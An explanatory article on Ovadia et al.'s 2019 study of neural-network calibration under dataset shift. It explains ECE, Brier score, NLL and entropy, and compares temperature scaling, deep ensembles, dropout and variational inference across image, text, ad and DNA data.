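# "Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) and calibration under dataset shift

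## How a model's confidence is produced and checked

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google Research and DeepMind compared the main methods for estimating how likely a neural network's answers are to be right. They tested each method on data increasingly different from the training data. Every method's probability estimates became less reliable as the difference grew, but averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks remained the most reliable method in most tests. These estimates matter for abstention, in which a program passes uncertain cases to a person, such as a doubtful scan to a doctor. Abstention works only if the estimated probabilities drop when errors become likely.

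### From raw scores to a probability

The networks in the study are classifiers. Each one sorts inputs, such as photographs or news posts, into *K* classes that its designers fixed before training. The last layer outputs one raw score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Taking the exponential of each score gives a positive number, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the results add up to 1. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, here "cat", and its confidence is that probability, 0.84.

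Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, not on whether they are all high or all low. Scores of 104, 102 and 101 would give the same three probabilities. Because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the listed classes, the network also cannot output "none of these". The formula doesn't ensure that predictions with a probability of 0.84 are right 84% of the time. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned against treating softmax output as a measure of model uncertainty. They sketched a two-class problem in which softmax assigns a point far from all the training data to one class with probability 1.

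Whether confidence does match a success rate is a matter of measurement, and the name for the match is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, if $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ the right one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

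$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence is lower than its accuracy. This calibration condition covers only the answer the model chooses. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) also describes a stricter version, in which every probability in the output must match the frequency of its class.

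### Shifted data and out-of-class data

The probability in that definition is taken over data from a particular source, so a model is calibrated only for that source and can lose calibration when the source changes. Test data from the same source as the training data is called clean data. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Ovadia and colleagues studied two forms of it.

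Shifted data consists of altered inputs whose correct label is still one of the classes the model can predict, such as a rotated digit or a blurred photograph of a dog. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night.

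Out-of-class data belongs to none of the model's classes, like a letter of the alphabet fed to a network that sorts digits. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term semantic shift for such new classes. Every possible answer is wrong here, so accuracy has no meaning, and a tester can only check whether the probabilities spread out over the classes. Shifted data still has right answers, so a tester can compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and confidence falls with it, users can still tell how far to rely on the model.

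### Measuring the gap

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into *M* groups by their confidence in the chosen answer (Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width), takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the *n* predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

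A network might classify 100 clean images into two classes, making 60 predictions at confidence 0.95 and getting 57 right, and making the other 40 at 0.70 and getting 28 right. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. If the images then shift, perhaps because the camera lens has fogged, the network might make 50 predictions at 0.95 and get 35 right, and make the other 50 at 0.70 and get 25 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are now 0.25 and 0.20, and each group holds half the images, so the ECE is 0.225.

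Accuracy has fallen from 85% to 60%, but mean confidence has fallen only from 0.85 to 0.825, so anyone monitoring confidence alone would notice almost no change. If a rule accepts every answer with confidence above 0.9 and sends the rest to a person, the shift raises the error rate among accepted answers from 5% to 30%.

ECE has well-known faults. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) pointed out that it uses only the highest probability, although a physician may also care about the second most likely disease. They also showed that errors can cancel inside a group. If half the answers in a group have confidence 0.91 and are right 99% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and are right 91% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the measured gap is zero. The choice of groups also affects the result, and Nixon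 and colleagues found that different calibration measures ranked the same correction methods in different orders.

Finer groups do not fully solve this, since each then holds too few examples for a stable estimate. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show that, for two-class problems and without assumptions about the data, no estimator of a squared version of ECE is accurate in every case, and collecting more test examples does not reduce the worst-case error. Their alternative compares neighbouring predictions in a ranked list and needs no groups. Researchers still report ECE. *Calibration in One Go* (2026), for example, reports it for every experiment and lists its limitations.

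A more basic problem, which better estimation cannot fix, is that a perfectly calibrated model can be useless. Suppose 70% of the photographs in a collection show dogs. A model that outputs 0.7 for "dog" on every photograph is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs don't help identify which photographs show dogs. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept a popular image network's answers but replaced all its confidences with one constant, its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. On the remaining 40,000 images, the constant had an ECE, the usual measure of calibration error, of 0.0018, compared with 0.0259 for temperature scaling, the standard correction, even though a constant can't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

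Two other measures catch the trick. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer, which counts as 1 for the right class *y* and 0 for the others:

$$\text{BS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y] \big)^2$$

Some papers divide this by *K*. Ovadia and colleagues print the formula that way, but the scores they report for ImageNet, all above 0.5, are possible only without the division. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, looks only at the probability of the right class:

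$$\text{NLL} = -\log p_y$$

Testers average the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL) over all predictions, and lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities and gains nothing by stating a constant confidence instead. In Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, a constant confidence scored 0.275 on the Brier score and 1.45 on NLL, while temperature scaling scored 0.220 and 0.57.

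The Brier score equals uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the labels are. Resolution is how far the predictions depart from the base rates, and reliability is the calibration error. The dog model above has no calibration error and no resolution. Because the score combines these parts, a worse score may come from lost accuracy, lost calibration or both, and the cause cannot be identified from the total alone.

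The two rules also treat rare events differently. If a class with predicted probability 0.001 turns out to be right, its term in the Brier score is 0.998. Lowering that probability to 0.00001 barely increases the term, but it raises NLL from 6.9 to 11.5, and a prediction of exactly 0 makes NLL infinite. Mistakes about rare events therefore have little effect on the Brier score, while a few of them can dominate NLL.

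Predictive entropy requires no right answer, which makes it usable on out-of-class data:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes share it equally. It cannot show whether that spread is justified, because it is calculated without the true label. It also does not distinguish randomness in the label from the model's lack of knowledge. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) reports a test in which entropy was at its maximum both at a point where the label was close to pure chance and at a point where the label was not random at all but the model lacked the knowledge to predict it.

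Applied to the 100 images, the measures come out as follows.

| | Clean | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 60% |
| Mean confidence | 0.85 | 0.825 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.225 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.563 |
| NLL | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Mean predictive entropy | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The last two rows agree on clean data because entropy is the average NLL a model would get if its probabilities were true, and on the clean images they are. After the shift, the entropy is 0.40, but the actual NLL is more than twice that.

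### What each method computes

The study compared seven methods. One, which the paper calls "vanilla", is a single network that outputs its softmax probabilities without adjustment.

Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number *T* before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With *T* = 2, the probabilities for cat, dog and fox in the earlier example change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Changing *T* never changes the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect accuracy. Engineers fit *T* after training by minimising NLL on held-out clean data while keeping the network fixed. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at the best *T*, the observed NLL equals the NLL implied by the model's own probabilities, as in the clean column of the table. It also proves that a higher temperature raises the classifier's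 entropy on every input, familiar or not, unless the scores are already tied.

The other five methods average several predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

Here each $\theta_m$ is one setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The methods differ in where the settings come from.

A deep ensemble's predictions come from *M* separately trained networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained every network on the full dataset and found that random starts and shuffled examples made the networks different enough. Results were worse when they trained each network on its own random resample of the data, a common practice with other kinds of model. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Ovadia and colleagues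 used ten networks.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network many times with different units off, and averaged the results. They derived this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which averages over all possible weights in proportion to how plausible the training data makes them.

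Stochastic variational inference, or SVI, approximates the same ideal more directly. In the version that Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) described in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, each weight has a bell curve with a mean and a spread in place of a single value, which doubles the number of quantities to learn. Training looks for the distribution *q* over weights *w* that minimises

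$$\text{KL}\big[q(w) \,\|\, P(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\big]$$

The first term penalizes *q* for moving away from *P*(*w*), a distribution chosen before seeing any data, and the second rewards weights that fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$. To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights from *q* and averages their outputs.

The remaining two methods apply dropout or SVI to the last layer only. The earlier layers run once and only the last layer repeats, so these methods add little computation. Full dropout and full SVI repeat the whole computation for every sample. In the study, full dropout used 128 passes per image on ImageNet. An ensemble of ten needs ten passes and ten times the training and storage.

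### The gap before 2019

Guo and colleagues had drawn attention to calibration two years earlier. They found that a small five-layer network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, whereas a 110-layer network on the same images was far more accurate but heavily overconfident. They argued that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training objective, the NLL, by raising its confidence, and that it does so beyond what is justified on new data. In one of their runs, test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while test NLL rose.

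On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, and finding *T* took a fraction of a second. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ECE from 0.165 to 0.255 because it overfitted the held-out set.

All of this assumed, as Guo and colleagues stated, that the training, held-out and test data came from the same distribution. That rarely stays true for long once a system is deployed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had tested ensembles and dropout on classes absent from the training data, but as far as Ovadia and colleagues knew, nobody had compared the available methods at scale under dataset shift.

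## What the 2019 study tested and found

Ovadia and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets. They trained every network on clean data, then tested it on shifted data, out-of-class data, or both.

### The data and the shifts

| Training data | Network | Shifted data | Out-of-class data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: handwritten digits | LeNet, a small image network | Digits rotated or moved sideways | Letters |
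| CIFAR-10: small photographs in 10 classes | ResNet, 20 layers | 16 corruptions at 5 strengths | Photographs of house numbers |
| ImageNet: photographs in 1,000 classes | ResNet, 50 layers | The same 16 corruptions at 5 strengths | None |
| 20 Newsgroups: posts from 10 of 20 discussion groups | LSTM, which reads text word by word | None | Posts from the other 10 groups; unrelated sentences |
| Criteo: 37 million records of online ads | Three hidden layers | Categories replaced at random | None |
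| DNA fragments from 10 classes of bacteria | Convolutional network | None | DNA from 60 other classes |

The corruptions come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs that damage photographs in ways a camera might, such as grainy noise as in poor light, blur from a moving camera, frost on the lens, and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five strengths, so 16 corruptions give 80 damaged copies of a test set. The programs were not designed to fool a particular network, so the tests measure how a model copes with ordinary bad conditions, not with an attacker.

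In the Criteo data, the network predicts whether a user will click on an ad. Each record has 13 numbers and 26 categories. Ovadia et al. replaced each category with a random new one, raising the probability of replacement in steps. This roughly imitates a live advertising system, where categories appear and disappear over time.

The table lists the posts from the other ten newsgroups as out-of-class data. The paper describes them as shifted data, but they meet its own definition of out-of-class data because none of those groups is one of the network's output classes.

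The authors used an automated search to choose the settings, such as the learning rate and dropout rate, that gave the best log-likelihood on held-out clean data, so no method was tuned to the shifts. According to the main text, they skipped this search for ImageNet, but the appendix lists 125,000 held-out ImageNet images among the tuning data. Each ensemble had ten members. Dropout and SVI averaged 300 samples per prediction on digits, 128 on photographs and ads, and five on text.

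### Corrupted photographs

Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the corruptions grew stronger. A table in the appendix gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each method's ECE across the 80 corrupted test sets, along with its median Brier score. The 75th percentile describes a severe case, since three quarters of the method's ECE values lie below it.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE (25th / 50th / 75th) | CIFAR-10 Brier | ImageNet ECE (25th / 50th / 75th) | ImageNet Brier |
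|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.667 |
| SVI | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 / 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.034 / 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.723 |
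| Last-layer SVI | 0.058 / 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.065 / 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.766 |

On CIFAR-10, the plain network's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was about 13 percentage points on the median corrupted set and 29 points or more on the worst quarter of sets. Temperature scaling cut the median error by more than half, but its advantage shrank as conditions worsened. Its ECE at the 75th percentile was eight times its ECE at the 25th.

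Ensembles were not the best-calibrated method under mild shift. At the 25th percentile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling, dropout and SVI all had a lower ECE than the ensemble, and dropout was still marginally ahead at the median. At the 75th percentile, the ensemble had the lowest ECE, at 0.110, followed by dropout at 0.174. The pattern was stronger on ImageNet, where dropout was slightly better at the 25th percentile, but the ensemble's ECE was about half of dropout's at the 75th.

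Ensembles had the best Brier scores, which also reward accuracy, at every quartile on both datasets. Some of that lead comes from better classification, since ensembles also had the highest accuracy on corrupted photographs.

On ImageNet, dropout's ECE was well below the plain network's at all three quartiles, but its Brier score and log-likelihood were worse at all three. A method can be better calibrated and still have a worse Brier score if its probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones less well, which probably happened here. A lack of tuning may have contributed; one peer reviewer of the 2019 paper asked for better-tuned dropout models in the final version. The paper's statement that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling" on photographs holds for ECE but not for the ImageNet Brier scores.

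The appendix tables have two faults. For CIFAR-10, they list the plain network's negative log-likelihood as 2.356 at the 25th percentile and 0.578 at the 75th. A 25th percentile cannot exceed a 75th, so the labels are almost certainly reversed; the ImageNet rows are in the right order. The Brier scores also omit the division by the number of classes that the paper's formula includes, so comparing them with scores that follow the formula requires dividing the CIFAR-10 figures by 10 and the ImageNet figures by 1,000.

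A later analysis of the study's predictions, *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020), supports the CIFAR-10 results. For each image, it built a set of likely classes meant to contain the right one 95% of the time, then counted how often the sets did. Under strong corruption, the sets from ensembles, dropout and temperature scaling contained the right class most often. Temperature scaling produced the largest sets, which makes its success less useful because a set that lists most of the classes does little to identify the image.

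*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a different ResNet, shorter training and ensembles of four. Its results for the plain network, dropout and ensembles closely matched the 2019 results on clean and corrupted images.

### SVI's success on digits

On MNIST, SVI did best. Accuracy fell in much the same way for all the methods as the digits were rotated or moved, so the methods differed mostly in their probabilities. SVI was the least accurate method on clean digits, but under strong shift it had the best Brier score by a wide margin. It had the lowest confidence overall, and its high-confidence predictions were correct more often than those of any other method. Nearly every method except the plain network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

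This result did not carry over to larger problems. To train SVI on CIFAR-10 at all, Ovadia et al. applied it to only one layer in each block of the network, removed a standard step that rescales the signals between layers, and tuned the starting values carefully. At the 75th percentile, SVI's Brier score of 0.604 was second only to the ensemble's 0.572. They reported no full SVI results for ImageNet or the newsgroups, and concluded that SVI is hard to get working on large datasets and on text networks.

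Later attempts to scale up SVI ran into the same difficulty. According to *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a prominent 2021 implementation by Nado and colleagues reduced SVI's penalty for departing from the preset weight distribution to between 0.5% and 45% of its proper value during training. It also kept moving that distribution, which is supposed to stay fixed, so that its mean matched the weights learned so far. With changes this large, good results from a large network are weak evidence of how SVI performs as its theory defines it.

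Two of the study's reviewers asked why SVI did best on MNIST but not elsewhere, and one wondered whether the result was a fluke. The type of shift may matter as well as the size of the problem. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) tested the same form of variational inference on MNIST digits altered by Gaussian noise, motion blur and changes of scale, and found it less accurate than an ordinary network with a single setting of the weights. This doesn't contradict the 2019 Brier result, because it concerns accuracy, on which SVI had not excelled in 2019 either. But it makes it risky to expect the same benefit from SVI under every shift, even on digits.

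### Ad clicks

The Criteo results are the least favourable to ensembles. At the median level of category replacement, ensembles had the best Brier score, 0.366 against 0.373 for dropout and 0.385 for the plain network, but dropout scored better than ensembles once the replacement probability passed 60%. Dropout also had the better ECE at the median, 0.085 against 0.100, and ensembles had very slightly worse ECE than the plain network at all three quartiles.

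The ensemble ranked differently on two measures of calibration. Its ECE was only middling, but when Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into its parts, the ensemble had a better calibration term than the other methods at most levels of replacement. Its resolution, or how far its predictions depart from the overall click rate, fell faster than that of any other method. Dropout did better under heavy replacement because it lost both calibration and resolution more slowly.

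Temperature scaling made the network's probabilities worse here. Median ECE was 0.113 with it and 0.097 without it, and Brier score and log-likelihood were also worse at every quartile. It had been fitted on clean records, and on the altered ones it moved the probabilities in the wrong direction.

A simple benchmark puts all these scores in perspective. About 25% of the records are clicks. A model that ignored the record and gave every ad a 25% chance of a click would have a Brier score of about 0.375:

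$$0.25 \times (0.75^2 + 0.75^2) + 0.75 \times (0.25^2 + 0.25^2) = 0.375$$

At the median level of shift, the plain network and temperature scaling did worse than this constant guess. At the 75th percentile, dropout beat ensembles and had the best score, 0.393, but the constant guess would still have been a better choice than any network in the comparison.

SVI probably learned to answer "no click" with near certainty for every one of these records. A network that did so would have a Brier score of about 0.5 and an ECE of about 0.25. SVI scored 0.512 and 0.254 at all three quartiles, regardless of how many categories the authors replaced. They left it out of the main comparison because it performed so poorly.

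### Inputs from none of the classes

The study also gave digit-trained networks letters to classify, and most methods made predictions with low entropy and high confidence. SVI was again the exception, with clearly higher entropy.

When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given images of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a temperature above 1 also raises entropy on familiar images. Ensembles combined high entropy on house numbers with high accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, which is more useful for filtering out unfamiliar images and keeping the rest. The two last-layer methods did worse than the plain network.

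The tests on text and DNA are closer to how abstention works in practice. The authors mixed clean and out-of-class inputs, discarded every answer below a confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the rest, counting any answer to an out-of-class input as an error. The plain network classified 95.5% of clean newsgroup posts correctly. Once out-of-class inputs were mixed in, ensembles were the most accurate at a given threshold. They were also the only method whose entropy was consistently higher on posts from the ten unfamiliar groups than on posts from familiar ones. With temperature scaling, uncertainty barely rose on the unfamiliar posts. Both last-layer methods made more high-confidence errors than the plain network, especially on the unrelated sentences.

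Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) built the DNA test in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* because a program that identifies bacteria from a patient's sample will encounter species that nobody has catalogued. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria. They trained on ten classes discovered before 2011 and tested on 60 discovered after 2016. They cut the DNA into fragments of 250 base pairs, a common length for sequencing machines.

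The networks in the 2019 comparison correctly classified about 80% of fragments from the ten known classes. Ensembles did best on the mixture of known and new bacteria, but fewer than 65% of their answers at confidence 0.9 or more were right. A laboratory that accepted those answers would expect at most one in ten to be wrong, when in fact more than one in three would be. The exact figure depends on how many new bacteria the mixture contains, but the networks are overconfident either way because they often gave the new fragments high confidence.

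Ren and colleagues measured how well confidence separates known DNA fragments from new ones. Given a random fragment of each kind, a single network gives the known one higher confidence about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An ensemble of ten reached 69%. Their own method reached about 76% without using a classifier's confidence. It compares a sequence's probability under a model of known bacterial DNA with its probability under a second model trained on randomly mutated DNA, so that features common to most DNA cancel out.

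### How many networks an ensemble needs

Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 under increasing blur. The Brier score kept improving with ensemble size, but five networks gave most of the gain. Returns also diminished on ImageNet and the DNA data. On the DNA data, going from one network to five raised the rate of correct separation by about five percentage points, and going from five to twenty added only about one more.

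Dropout and SVI also improved little beyond five samples per prediction, and their last-layer versions hardly improved at all with more samples. Doubling the width of a single network did not bring a benefit comparable to that of using more networks.

### The authors' advice and the released predictions

Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good accuracy and calibration on clean data do not usually carry over to shifted data. They recommended deep ensembles as the most robust method overall and considered five members sufficient. They also described the ranking of methods as mostly consistent across datasets, except on MNIST, though this is truer of first place than of the lower ranks. For example, by median Brier score, dropout came second of seven methods on CIFAR-10 and fifth of six on ImageNet.

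In January 2020, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, two of the study's authors, published a summary for a wider audience that overstated the results. They described ensembles as outperforming all the other methods, although SVI did better on digits and dropout did better on heavily altered ad records. They also warned that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". On corrupted photographs, temperature scaling lost much of its benefit but still had a lower ECE than the plain network at every quartile. Judging by the quartiles, it did worse than no correction only on Criteo. An engineer who has a single image network and cannot run an ensemble would be wrong to skip temperature scaling because of this study, but cannot assume that the correction will hold once the images change.

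Ovadia and colleagues released their code, trained models and predictions, so other researchers could apply new measures without retraining the networks. For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Criteo, they supplied predictions from five independently trained runs of each method. The ImageNet file has only one set of predictions per method, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how much the small differences between methods would vary between training runs.

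Google no longer maintains the benchmark's code. *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* (Nado and Tran, 2021) introduced its successor, Uncertainty Baselines, as a merger of the benchmark with two other collections. At launch, it covered 19 methods on nine datasets, including medical images of the eye and Wikipedia comments. Its developers had tuned each method extensively so that researchers would not compare new methods with weak versions of old ones.

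## Why averaging networks held up better than rescaling one

Temperature scaling and ensembling both reduce overconfidence, but temperature scaling lost much more of its benefit under strong corruption in the 2019 study. Temperature scaling adjusts the scores of a single network, whereas an ensemble's confidence also falls when its members disagree. Researchers dispute how much of the ensembles' advantage comes from that disagreement and how much from ensembles being better classifiers.

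### One correction for every input

Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 4, 2 and 0. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence from 0.87 to 0.67 without changing its answer. If the network is right on 67% of the clean images that produce these scores, its confidence now matches its accuracy on those images.

Engineers then keep the temperature fixed, so every image that produces the scores 4, 2 and 0 gets a confidence of 0.67, whether it is sharp or blurred. If the network is right on only half of the blurred images with those scores, it is overconfident by 17 percentage points. A temperature of about 4.2 would remove the gap, but finding that value requires labelled blurred images.

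Blur often brings the raw scores closer together, so a rescaled network's confidence does fall somewhat under shift. But the size of that fall depends on the network's own scores, which may change too little. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested the 20-layer ResNet design on CIFAR-10. Between clean images and the strongest corruption, a single network's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 68.9%, while its mean confidence, calculated from the paper's accuracy and calibration figures, fell only from 97.0% to 90.6%.

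### What disagreement adds

Now suppose five networks have to choose between classes A and B on an unusual input.

| | Probability of A | Confidence in own answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 (A) | 0.095 |
| Network 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 (A) | 0.095 |
| Network 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 (B) | 0.180 |
| Network 4 | 0.90 | 0.90 (A) | 0.180 |
| Network 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 (B) | 0.320 |
| Average of the five | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.174 |
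| Ensemble | 0.62 | 0.62 (A) | 0.471 |

Each network gives its chosen class a fairly high probability, and these confidences average 0.90. The ensemble averages the probabilities before picking a class, so its confidence is 0.62. If all five networks had given A a probability of 0.90, their average confidence would be unchanged, but the ensemble's would rise to 0.90. Rescaling network 4 alone would produce the same confidence in both cases.

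The last column measures uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the prediction would differ. With this measure, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

$$U(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{Var}_m\big(p_{m,k}\big)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

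In the example, 0.471 = 0.174 + 0.297, so disagreement accounts for nearly two thirds of the ensemble's uncertainty.

The disagreement term also equals the difference between the members' average Brier score and the ensemble's. If A is the right answer, the members average 0.586 and the ensemble scores 0.289. If B is right, the figures are 1.066 and 0.769. The ensemble's score is lower, and therefore better, by 0.297 in both cases. Because the disagreement term is a variance, it cannot be negative, so an ensemble's Brier score is never worse than its members' average.

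Averaging is not guaranteed to improve calibration. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, so averaging tends to help overconfident networks but can make well-calibrated ones underconfident. This may be why ensembles were not the best-calibrated method under mild corruption in the 2019 study.

### Separate starts reach different functions

Averaging achieves little if the members all make the same predictions. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* tested an efficient kind of ensemble whose members share most of their weights. Disagreement between the members stayed near zero in every test, and calibration improved only marginally.

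*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) offers an explanation for why full ensembles avoid this problem. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and each random start leads training to a different one. Dropout and common forms of variational inference stay near a single solution, where the networks make similar predictions.

To test this, they trained image networks from several random starts and compared the predicted labels. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed, while networks from separate starts disagreed much more. They also sampled networks around a trained one by using dropout, by moving the weights in random directions, and by drawing weights from two kinds of bell curve fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. Some of these samples had weights far from the original's but still made similar predictions.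 At the same accuracy, separately trained networks disagreed more than the samples did, and the difference was larger on harder datasets and with stronger networks.

Fort and colleagues also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on images of house numbers. They measured disagreement by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which replaces the variance term when entropy is the measure of uncertainty. The divergence was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.155 for networks sampled along random directions, and 0.087 and 0.034 for those sampled from the two bell curves. On corrupted photographs, the gap between separate training and sampling widened as the corruption grew stronger. They concluded that the greater disagreement among separately trained networks explains the 2019 result, since averaging similar functions does not reduce overconfidence.

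The experiments show that separately trained networks disagree more and that ensembles of them perform better, but not that the disagreement keeps confidence close to accuracy. Seligmann and colleagues' result for SWAG is hard to reconcile with that explanation. SWAG fits a bell curve to weights saved during one training run, much like the two bell-curve methods that produced so little disagreement in Fort and colleagues' experiments.

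| CIFAR-10, clean → strongest corruption | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% → 68.9% | 97.0% → 90.6% | 0.045 → 0.217 |
| SWAG | 92.1% → 69.6% | 87.9% → 70.8% | 0.042 → 0.018 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% → 73.3% | 94.1% → 80.8% | 0.010 → 0.075 |

SWAG was better calibrated than the ensemble under the strongest corruption, partly because it was already underconfident on clean images. But its confidence also fell further, by 17 points compared with 13 for the ensemble, so in this test networks sampled from around one solution did become less confident under the shift.

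### Whether one larger network could do the same

Ensemble members disagree more on shifted images. Abe and colleagues asked whether they disagree more than their own uncertainty would predict. They built 13 ensembles of five networks each and compared disagreement on clean and shifted images at the same level of average member uncertainty. The shifted images included newly collected versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, and CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but uses photographs from ImageNet.

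When ensemble members were equally uncertain, they disagreed by nearly the same amount on clean and shifted images, with a difference of about 1% in the main examples. The ensembles became less certain under shift only because each member became less certain and disagreement rose with it. So the disagreement of 0.297 in the worked example would not identify the input as unfamiliar, because familiar images that leave the members equally uncertain tend to produce about as much disagreement.

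Exact Bayesian averaging behaves differently, as Abe and colleagues showed with a Gaussian process, a model simple enough for the exact calculation. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5. The plausible functions under the model spread out much more between −5 and 0 than in the fitted range, even where the noise in the data was the same. They therefore advised against using disagreement within an ensemble to measure uncertainty that more data could reduce.

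They also compared performance on clean and shifted images across hundreds of single networks and ensembles. A single network's performance on clean images largely determined its performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same relationship. By this account, ensembles do better under shift because they already do better on clean images, and a single network that matches an ensemble on clean images should do as well under shift.

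In one of their comparisons, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single network four times as wide both classified 94.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. On the newly collected test set, they scored 86.1% and 86.3%, respectively. Their Brier scores were also nearly identical on both sets. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 tended to occur on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on clean data and 0.76 on shifted data. However, the wide network has about four times as many weights as the whole ensemble, because the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width.

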